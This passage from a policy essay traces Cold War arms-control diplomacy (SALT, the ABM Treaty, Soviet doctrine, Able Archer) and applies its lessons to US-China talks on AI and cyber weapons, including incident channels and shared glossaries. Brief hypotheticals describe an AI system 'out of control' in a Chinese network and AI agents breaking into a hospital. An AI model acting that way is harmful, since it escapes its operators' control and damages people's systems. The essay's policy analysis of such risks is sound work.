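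In a letter of August 1967 held by the National Security Archive (1967), the US ambassador to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, reported that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately. Dobrynin said that the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when he talked to Dobrynin alone, and that lunch ended before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin also said that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that a diplomat could not answer the technical arguments of those who opposed an agreement. Thompson took him to mean the military. The State Department's list of Soviet guests at the second lunch includes a KGB general but nobody from the Defence Ministry.

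Moscow agreed in 1968 to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. A news commentary from that year, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara, who had warned publicly of the arms race's "mad momentum". But the Soviet missile force was also catching up with the American one, so limits would no longer have preserved an American lead. Johnson called off the opening of talks when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August.

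### SALT and the ABM Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in Helsinki in November 1969, and the delegations soon found that they defined "strategic" differently. The Soviet side applied it to any weapon that could reach the other superpower's territory. This definition included American aircraft based in Europe but excluded Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The American side counted only weapons of intercontinental range. Parity meant a different balance of forces under each definition, and the negotiators put the question off.

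The talks also spread information within the Soviet delegation, because the Americans told Soviet diplomats details of Soviet weapons that the Soviet military had kept from them. According to John Newhouse's history of the talks, *Cold Dawn* (1973), General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss such details in front of Soviet civilians.

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. With so few interceptors, neither country could protect most of its cities, so each would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. McNamara had recommended this at Glassboro. Moscow also had a reason to sign that did not depend on his theory. The United States was ahead in missile-defence technology, and a treaty would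 stop it from exploiting its lead.

The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries, including military officers, met privately to discuss ambiguous conduct and doubts about compliance. In 1973, for example, the Americans noticed unfamiliar new Soviet silos. If these held missiles, they would break the limits in an accompanying agreement on offensive weapons. The Soviet commissioners explained that the silos were launch-control centres, and further American observation supported this.

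Another dispute concerned the treaty's ban on testing air-defence systems "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define. In 1973 and 1974, the Soviet Union operated an air-defence radar during missile tests, and the Americans suspected that the radar was tracking the missiles. The Soviet side said it had used the radar for safety and measurement. The activity stopped after the Americans raised it, and in 1978 the commission agreed on what the phrase meant.

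The commission worked less well when one side had deliberately broken the rules. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Soviet officials insisted for years that this one was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the violation only in 1989.

### Did Soviet planners accept the American theory?

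In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler attributed the two governments' shared idea of nuclear arms control largely to an American "epistemic community", a network of specialists with common beliefs about cause and effect. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations about one came from theories and models, which these specialists supplied. The specialists first persuaded officials in Washington and then spread their ideas to Soviet counterparts.

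In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traced how Soviet scientists who had met Americans at Pugwash and elsewhere took the argument against missile defences to their leaders. He also described how American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in 1986, after Moscow had resisted on-site monitoring for decades. Few Soviet scientists could reach the top leaders, but a leader they persuaded could act without winning over a legislature.

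It is difficult to show that such meetings changed policy. *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reductions in Europe* (Conetta, 1989) reports on a meeting of Soviet and American specialists in September 1988. That December, Mikhail Gorbachev announced large unilateral troop cuts. He may have listened to the specialists, but the failing Soviet economy also gave him a reason to make the cuts.

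Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, thought that Americans had mistaken their own theory for a shared one. He argued this in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", published in the magazine Commentary in July 1977. Gadecki (1977) reported in *U.S. Defense* that Pipes told a student audience that October that most members of Jimmy Carter's administration wrongly accepted the "theory of mutual destruction". A 1980 essay in The Harvard Crimson gives the history behind this view. From the mid-1950s, committees of Soviet politicians, officers and scientists considered whether the side that used nuclear weapons more effectively could win a war. According to the essay, they had concluded by 1959 that nuclear weapons were the decisive weapons of modern warfare.

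If Pipes was right, conversations with Soviet diplomats and scientists could mislead Americans. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, the Soviet Union worked hard after Glassboro to convince Americans that it shared their terms. Meanwhile, Soviet officers wrote about strategy in professional journals that were mostly classified, and few American researchers could read Russian well enough to use the rest.

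In 1976, Pipes led Team B, a group of outside experts asked by the director of central intelligence to challenge official estimates of Soviet aims. A member told the broadcaster WGBH that the group had found a Soviet strategy for fighting a nuclear war. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* took a less stark view. It said Soviet planners were trying to ensure that their country could survive and defeat its main enemy if deterrence failed, and hoped that this effort would help prevent war.

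### What the Soviet officers said

The best test of these claims is *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study by the Pentagon contractor BDM. Hines directed it, and his thesis uses the same interviews with Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials.

Some of their testimony contradicts Pipes's claim that Soviet leaders did not expect nuclear war to be mutual suicide, and suggests that those who knew the evidence did expect it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders learned that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of their industry. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev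 trembled when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise".

But Soviet planners had not adopted the American theory either. Hines found that they saw the ability to fight a nuclear war as part of deterring one. He acknowledged that Team B had noticed this. If war looked certain, many officers would have preferred to hit American forces before they could launch. From the late 1960s, planners put more weight on surviving an attack and retaliating, but pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

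The interviews also give Adler and Evangelista some support. Brezhnev relied heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed large investments in missile defence and favoured arms control and missiles that could survive an attack. But the interviews do not establish that Keldysh got these views from Americans. Burr and Savranskaya also report that Soviet officials understood why Washington considered their heavy land-based missiles destabilising. They built them anyway because these missiles were cheaper and Soviet geography made it hard to deploy submarines.

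The defence industry may have influenced the size of the Soviet arsenal more than strategic ideas did. According to Hines, the industry kept production lines open for its own benefit and delivered weapons the armed forces had not requested, and American analysts took this as evidence of aggressive plans. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the BDM study, was not fully persuaded of this.

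Hines also explains why well-informed Americans reached opposite conclusions about Soviet thinking. Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in the SALT negotiations, believed that Moscow had accepted mutual vulnerability. He relied mainly on published sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats. Hines talked mostly to people in the Soviet military and arms industry and found less acceptance among them. Dobrynin had warned Thompson in 1967 that Soviet diplomats struggled to win this argument at home.

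The way the United States deployed its missiles unintentionally led Soviet commanders to believe that it planned to fire first. Soviet satellites showed that US missile silos stood close together and had relatively weak protection. Since few of the missiles would survive an attack, the commanders inferred that they could not be meant for retaliation. Nearly all the officials Hines interviewed thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Their fear had some basis, because early American war plans included an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming.

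Each side's suspicion could then confirm the other's. The Team B member told WGBH that a second panel, appointed by Carter's national security adviser, had reached similar conclusions about Soviet war-fighting plans. By this account, Carter responded in 1980 with Presidential Directive 59, a new nuclear targeting policy. Soviet officials read the directive as a plan to kill their leaders in a surprise attack.

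Former Soviet officials talking to an American after the Cold War had reason to make their old plans sound defensive, and memory is unreliable. One insisted that the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, although the programme began in the 1970s. Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could and tried to interview people separately. Their accounts largely matched secret lectures from the Soviet General Staff Academy, which an Afghan colonel had copied in the 1970s and later passed to the United States. The officials also admitted to wanting superiority, which they are unlikely to have made up to look peaceful.

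### The Able Archer exercise

Soviet fear of a surprise attack seems to have peaked in the early 1980s. In 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to the History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. In November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

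Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A presidential intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that warnings about the danger from NATO exercises reached the Politburo. But Vojtech Mastny (2009) and Simon Miles (2020) drew on Warsaw Pact records to argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. In Miles's account, Soviet-bloc intelligence followed the exercise closely and understood what it was.

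The air alert is consistent with both views, since a cautious commander might raise readiness during any large enemy exercise. The BDM interviews establish a lasting Soviet fear of an American first strike, but they are weaker evidence that anyone expected one that week. Even if the sceptics are right, sixteen years of talks since Glassboro had not convinced Moscow that Washington wanted only to deter. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States.

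### The Vienna seminar of 1990

Military chiefs joined the exchange late. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, first brought General Staff officers from six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, into a working group. Then, from 16 January to 5 February 1990, the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe held a seminar on military doctrine in Vienna. The White House announced that General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would give the first American presentation. The chief of the Soviet General Staff also spoke.

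The two sides first had to explain what they meant by "doctrine." In Soviet usage, it covered a state's whole official view of war, including its political aims, while American officers used it for the principles that guide forces in action. In 1987, the Warsaw Pact announced that its doctrine was defensive, which some Western observers dismissed as propaganda. The seminar gave them a way to test the claim. According to the Vienna Document of 1990, published by the Federation of American Scientists, participants discussed doctrine in relation to the posture, structure and activities of their conventional forces, so an officer who called his army defensive could expect to be asked why it had so many tanks and what its exercises were preparing for.

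The day after the seminar closed, a British defence minister told Parliament that it had been an important and useful opportunity, according to Hansard. The participants decided to hold another in 1991. But the Berlin Wall had already fallen when the first seminar met, and Soviet troops were preparing to leave Eastern Europe, so it cannot show how well the method works between states that still expect to fight. More than 30 chiefs of staff attended a later seminar in 1998, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998). A 2006 seminar, which Russia had requested, was less harmonious. Russian representatives attacked NATO's expansion and said that the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe had lost its value, according to AFP's *Discord At East West Military Doctrine Seminar* (2006).

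### What carries over to AI and cyber weapons

McNamara could explain why missile defences were dangerous without revealing anything about American missiles, and Soviet scientists could check his reasoning themselves. American and Chinese scientists could discuss the danger of intrusions into nuclear command networks in the same way.

The Soviet record also suggests that talks on AI weapons should include the officers who will operate them and the companies that build them. Even if American and Chinese diplomats and professors agree on what an AI weapon must never do, the officers may have other plans, and the companies may have more influence than either group. Each side would also benefit from asking how its forces look from outside. Americans knew why their silos stood close together, but a satellite photograph could not show the reasons.

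Only two states had nuclear arsenals large enough to matter in SALT, whereas an understanding between Washington and Beijing would leave out many of those who conduct cyber operations. The Standing Consultative Commission could compare a Soviet explanation with American observations of the site. A similar body for cyber weapons would need network records that both the victim and the suspect have reasons to withhold. The closest precedent for its work is the dispute over testing "in an ABM mode", because that dispute was about what a system was doing, which could not be determined from its appearance alone.

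Washington and Moscow also had more time. The ABM Treaty was signed eight years after the Udaipur conference, and the argument against missile defences still applied by then because missiles took years to design and build. An AI model may be obsolete within months, so American and Chinese officials would do better to discuss lasting dangers, such as interference with nuclear command and control, than the features of particular models.

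## Choosing the channel, the participants and the agenda

Governments that want to discuss AI and cyber weapons must choose who should talk, how openly, and about what. Earlier arms talks involved the same choices. Robert McNamara argued against missile defences to Alexei Kosygin over a crowded lunch, and the Soviet ambassador thought McNamara would have done better in private. The United States and China have tried several arrangements since 2019.

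### Who should take part

Leaders can overrule quarrelling ministries and order their forces to behave differently, but they have little time. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, they discussed North Korea, Russia, Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways as well as AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Leaders can decide to hold talks and approve a sentence or two that officials have drafted, but they are unlikely to work out what counts as an autonomous weapon.

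Diplomats can meet more often than military officers, but unlike the officers, they may know little about how their own forces operate. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to tell him that no US attack was coming, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. The assurance carried some weight because Milley would have known about any preparations.

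Finding the right counterpart can be hard because people with the same title may have different powers. In 2021, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands China's armed forces. Beijing considered Austin's counterpart to be its defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who ranked below Xu.

Intelligence chiefs can meet discreetly and usually have direct access to their leaders. In November 2022, the CIA director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies also run many cyber operations, so their officials know what a redline would restrict. However, their job is to collect secrets, which makes the other side guarded. Any official talks raise this problem to some degree. Chinese delegates, for example, had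 a reason to say less if they read that former US officials recommended AI talks in July 2026 partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Private experts can try out ideas without committing their governments, and can keep meeting when officials have stopped, but officials don't have to listen to them.

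### Secrecy, scope and linkage

Secrecy lets officials explore a compromise before opponents at home can attack it, but it can also exclude the people who understand the details. In 1971, Henry Kissinger and Anatoly Dobrynin privately settled the outline of the first missile agreements. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, learned of the deal only when it was nearly public. The deal left unclear whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines. Smith complained about the episode in his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980).

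Publishing an understanding lets officers and companies know what their leaders have accepted, and makes the understanding harder to deny later. But publicity can be awkward for leaders when the talks conflict with what they tell voters. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first round of AI talks under Trump took place while he was publicly rejecting guardrails on the technology. A common compromise is to keep the discussion confidential and publish its main results.

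Governments also have to decide how much to discuss. Shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects on which Chinese and American interests overlap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wanted limits but proposed a longer list of subjects, including AI-related redlines in nuclear command. The newsletter aisafetychina summarised both views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Narrow talks are easier to start and staff, but if they leave out military matters, they will do little about the misreadings that could start a war.

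Linkage means making progress in one set of talks depend on another dispute. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger tried it in 1969, when they told Moscow that arms talks would depend partly on its help elsewhere, including Vietnam. Linkage gives leverage to whichever side needs the talks less, but it also allows other disputes to disrupt them. Some American hardliners therefore oppose it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls on technology exports to China but wants those controls kept out of AI safety talks. Cai worries that Washington will use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI and scientific exchange.

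### The US-Chinese talks from 2019 to 2026

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They wanted to understand how each country decides to use AI in its security systems, and whether both could accept common limits. The two teams met in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept meeting through the pandemic and changes of US president, and had held 14 rounds by mid-2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly.

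On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the meeting's failure on mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The talks drifted into politics and trade, and the American specialists who had come to discuss AI testing had few counterparts to compare methods with.

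The US and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years after the Geneva meeting, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. But Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the newsletter credits the Geneva meeting for this. MacCarthy and Schonander think each country already had its own reasons for the policy, and that officials negotiated only when and where to announce it. The two accounts are compatible, since the Geneva talks could have prompted the announcement without changing either country's policy.

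In April 2026, an announcement by Anthropic gave the governments a new reason to talk. The company said that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so that they could protect their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander regard the announcement as the turning point. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

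The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. The first session took place about four months later, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations between the two countries, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade consultations gave the AI talks an existing timetable and access to senior economic officials. They also linked AI to tariffs in practice, because a breakdown over trade could now interrupt the AI talks too. The officers who would use military AI were unlikely to attend trade consultations.

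Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with its next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the visit left disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved.

Beijing did not want the bilateral talks to become the main forum for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have that role, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai had also warned against a closed club of technological powers. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, suggested extending the agreement on nuclear decisions to Britain, France and Russia. Two governments can compare military assumptions more easily than 190 can,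 but other nuclear powers could also misread an AI system.

### The session promised for November 2026

The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 8 October, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible department without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue first meet?"). The foreign ministry was apparently not arranging the meeting.

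Later that month, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was more cautious that day, saying there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that the United States had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

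A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as forthcoming. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached their understanding on human involvement in military AI. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

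In early December there was no public confirmation that the promised session had been held or cancelled, so it is not known who led it or what it covered, if it happened. Officials may have met quietly, since Rubio's remark shows that some exchanges had escaped public notice. They may also have treated the preparations for Shenzhen as a substitute. The leaders' understanding does not prove that the session took place, because they could have reached it without a separate meeting of experts.

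### A modest exchange or a standing body

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings between technical experts from the main government agencies on each side. The experts would discuss three dangers: AI that helps people attack computer networks, AI that helps them make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They would compare ways of preventing harm and share methods of testing models before release, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Senior officials would attend if the other side sent its own, but they would bring the experts along.

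Neither side would have to give anything up in return for the other's cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. If American experts described a test that reveals whether a model can design a cyberattack, Chinese experts could adopt it because it works, whether or not Washington promised anything. Redlines might come later, once the two sides trusted each other more. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The United States would not press China to abandon open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

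This plan avoids many of the arguments that spoiled the Geneva meeting. But Bessent's stated aim was to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, and exchanging good practice may not be enough to do that. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem. They want experts to work on it together, but a government that thought a particular release too dangerous would have to object somewhere else. They also reject a suggestion by the industry analyst Paul Triolo that the talks should define redlines for AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation, so soldiers would need another channel to explain their doctrine.

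Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more permanent body. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident, and review incidents afterwards. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group. Subgroups below it would bring together technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, including military ones. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases.

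If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, experts under the modest plan might already know each other and could get in touch. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a commitment to do so in urgent cases. With the standing body, officials would also have agreed beforehand what to report, and a subgroup that included companies could later examine what went wrong. But the standing body would be a larger organisation, so more officials would have to agree and a dispute could block the work in more places.

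By November 2026, the governments had adopted parts of both approaches. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's, and the incident channel performs one of the functions Godek and Elmgren wanted. The subgroups could come later, but officers need to join the talks early if the aim is to compare doctrines.

### The record of the maritime agreement

Godek and Elmgren took the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. The US and Chinese defence chiefs signed it in January 1998 so that their forces could discuss safety at sea and in the air above it. It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special sessions, and does not limit where either country's ships or aircraft may go.

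The agreement had its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. Diplomats negotiated their release, and the two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. They held another in 2009, after Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea.

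American officers wanted to use these meetings to discuss safe distances and radio calls, but their Chinese counterparts often objected to American surveillance itself, which they considered illegitimate so close to China's coast. The agreement did not resolve this dispute, but it gave officers a forum to raise particular encounters. In 2014, the two defence ministries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and decided to review them at the agreement's annual talks.

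China has repeatedly suspended military contacts to punish the United States. It did so after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled the maritime meetings and two other military channels. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The maritime talks, last held in December 2021, resumed in Honolulu the following April, and more meetings took place in 2025.

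The talks' effect on the safety of the two forces is unclear. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The talks were suspended for part of that period, but the increase had begun earlier. American officials reported a sharp fall after Biden met Xi, months before the maritime talks resumed. Orders from the top probably mattered more than consultations between officers, although the consultations could help officers apply those orders consistently.

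Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that a dialogue can last if the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both find it useful. The maritime agreement has lasted, reviving after every break. But a channel for incidents has to work during a crisis, when Beijing has been most likely to suspend talks. If the same body holds the meetings and passes on the warnings, a government that suspends the meetings may stop the warnings too. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel as separate items, but it is unclear whether one would continue if the other were suspended.

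A more technical body would not necessarily be safer from suspension over unrelated disputes. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry halted discussions on a new round of nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had barely begun, so Beijing gave up little by stopping them. A modest exchange between experts could be vulnerable for the same reason, at least until it had produced something both governments valued.

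### Whether officials listen to Track 2

One result of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue seems to have reached official policy. By early 2024, its members had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi made a similar statement that November. Brookings also reports that the dialogue's members agreed that AI-enabled weapons need human oversight, a subject the two countries' leaders took up in Shenzhen in 2026.

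The sequence suggests that the dialogue influenced the two leaders' statements, but does not prove it. The United States had publicly committed to human control of nuclear decisions in 2022, so the American experts may have been repeating their government's policy. The Chinese experts may have been doing the same. The main account of what the dialogue achieved also comes from one of the institutions that run it, and predates both leaders' statements.

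Recommendations for an incident channel raise the same difficulty. In May 2026, Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and the governments agreed to create one four months later. Cai and others had made similar suggestions. Because the remedy was obvious and several experts had proposed it, the agreement doesn't show which of them, if any, persuaded a minister.

Private talks were not enough to end the two-year gap in official ones. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams kept meeting throughout the gap. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly asked for a return to official talks in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. But the governments agreed to talk only after the Mythos announcement had made the danger harder to ignore. The experts' years of discussion may still have made it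 easier to choose subjects for the official talks.

Track 2 also failed to prevent the mismatch in Geneva. The two teams had met nine times by February 2024 and could have told their governments what kind of delegation to expect, though they may have done so without effect. Testimony from the negotiators, or a participant's memo that an official used to draft a statement, would be much stronger evidence of influence. Matthew Evangelista could trace how Soviet scientists had reached their leaders partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed and former officials were willing to talk. Researchers have no comparable access to Beijing's records of its AI talks.

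## Building a shared vocabulary

The clearest product of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is a pair of glossaries of AI terms, one American and one Chinese. Colin Kahl, the former US defence official who led the American team, recalled in the Brookings Institution webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that without shared definitions, the teams could not understand each other's views precisely. Dong Ting of Tsinghua added that everyone agreed that AI's risks needed to be managed, but the teams kept facing the question of what those risks were.

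In a crisis, an ambiguous term can lead a government to the wrong response. Suppose Washington warns Beijing that an American AI system is "out of control" in a Chinese network. If Chinese officials take this to mean that nobody can stop the system, they may shut down whole networks or retaliate. If they take it to mean that the system did something unintended and its operators have since switched it off, they can wait for details. Governments that have compared their terms beforehand know to ask which meaning applies.

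### Compiling a glossary step by step

The work begins with choosing terms that a government might misread in a crisis. "Escalation" and "loss of control" clearly qualify, while "robot" hardly does. The first Brookings and Tsinghua lists had separate entries for unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and under it, although the two sides barely differ about what these are. By February 2025, the teams had become more selective. They proposed 20 terms for AI risks and then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). (CISS is the university's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

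Each side then defines the terms from its own official texts, such as military dictionaries, directives and statements to the United Nations. These texts show what officers have learned to mean by a word, which a professor's own definition does not, though it may be clearer. The American team drew on the Pentagon's dictionary and its directive on autonomous weapons. The Chinese team drew on texts including the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary and a working paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. If no official definition exists, the team should say so. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote Tsinghua's entry on loss of control, began by noting that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI.

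The two sides should exchange definitions in writing and in both languages, because translations can go wrong. The English version of Li's entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) describes what terrorists might learn from AI "without insufficient management". The Chinese text means the opposite, "without effective management". Exchanging drafts before a meeting also gives experts time to think. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled in the webinar that the teams had sent each other memos before the early rounds, including some on how AI can fail. He thought these had weakened the case for rushing AI into military service, because each team could see that the other understood the dangers.

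Once the teams have both sets of definitions, they note for each term which events only one definition covers, and whether the difference comes from law, military practice or translation. They then apply both definitions to the same hypothetical cases, since similarly worded definitions may classify a weapon differently. In February 2025, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed terms and later held a scenario exercise about AI in command systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

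Publishing the shared vocabulary lets officers who never attended the talks use it and makes it harder for either side to quietly change a definition. The drafters then have to keep revising the vocabulary as weapons and policies change.

### One agreed definition or two

Rivals can negotiate a single definition of each term, or compile a parallel glossary in which each side defines the terms in its own way. Most of the earlier projects aimed for single definitions.

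In 2008, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. It mainly matched Chinese terms to English ones so that interpreters and specialists could use them consistently. Matching is nearly enough for a term such as "enrichment", because physics determines most of its meaning.

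In 2011, experts from the EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and Moscow State University published agreed definitions of 20 cyber terms in English and Russian. A second edition in 2014 added 20 more. They defined cyber war, for example, as an escalated conflict between states in which state actors attack cyber infrastructure as part of a military campaign. Under this definition, neither the theft of government files nor sabotage by a criminal gang is an act of war. The definitions did not bind either government.

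The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) published a glossary of 227 nuclear terms in 2015. China led the work. The governments issued the glossary themselves, which gave it an official standing that the experts' projects lacked. Existing agreements already supplied much of the wording for its many entries on nuclear material, inspections and treaties. Even so, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said in the Brookings webinar that the five powers had needed ten years of difficult discussions, and she dated their joint glossary to 2022. She found the glossary encouraging and hoped that China and the United States could reach some consensus on AI terms.

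A single definition is better when governments have to apply a rule. The American and Soviet commissioners had to agree on what testing "in an ABM mode" meant so they could judge whether a test broke the ABM Treaty. Similarly, two governments that promise to report AI incidents to each other need a common definition of an incident to know which events to report. But negotiators who must agree on every word are tempted to leave out the most contentious terms or settle for vague phrases.

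A parallel glossary is better when the aim is to learn how a rival thinks, because nobody has to concede anything and the differences remain visible. Dong found that work on terminology could continue even when other US-Chinese exchanges had become very difficult. However, a duty officer cannot use a parallel glossary to determine whether a particular event requires a call. Rivals could start with parallel definitions, see which differences would be dangerous, and then negotiate common wording for the few terms that their agreements depend on.

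### What the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries contain

The Brookings Institution (2024) published the American glossary on 30 August 2024. The Chinese glossary, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered terms under almost the same headings as the American one, from weapons to the relationship between people and machines. Its authors include two professors at China's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so the group had some knowledge of how the Chinese military uses these words.

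In March 2025, the American team added nine terms, including "catastrophic risk", "unintentional escalation" and "strategic stability". In January 2026, both sides released definitions of "loss of control".

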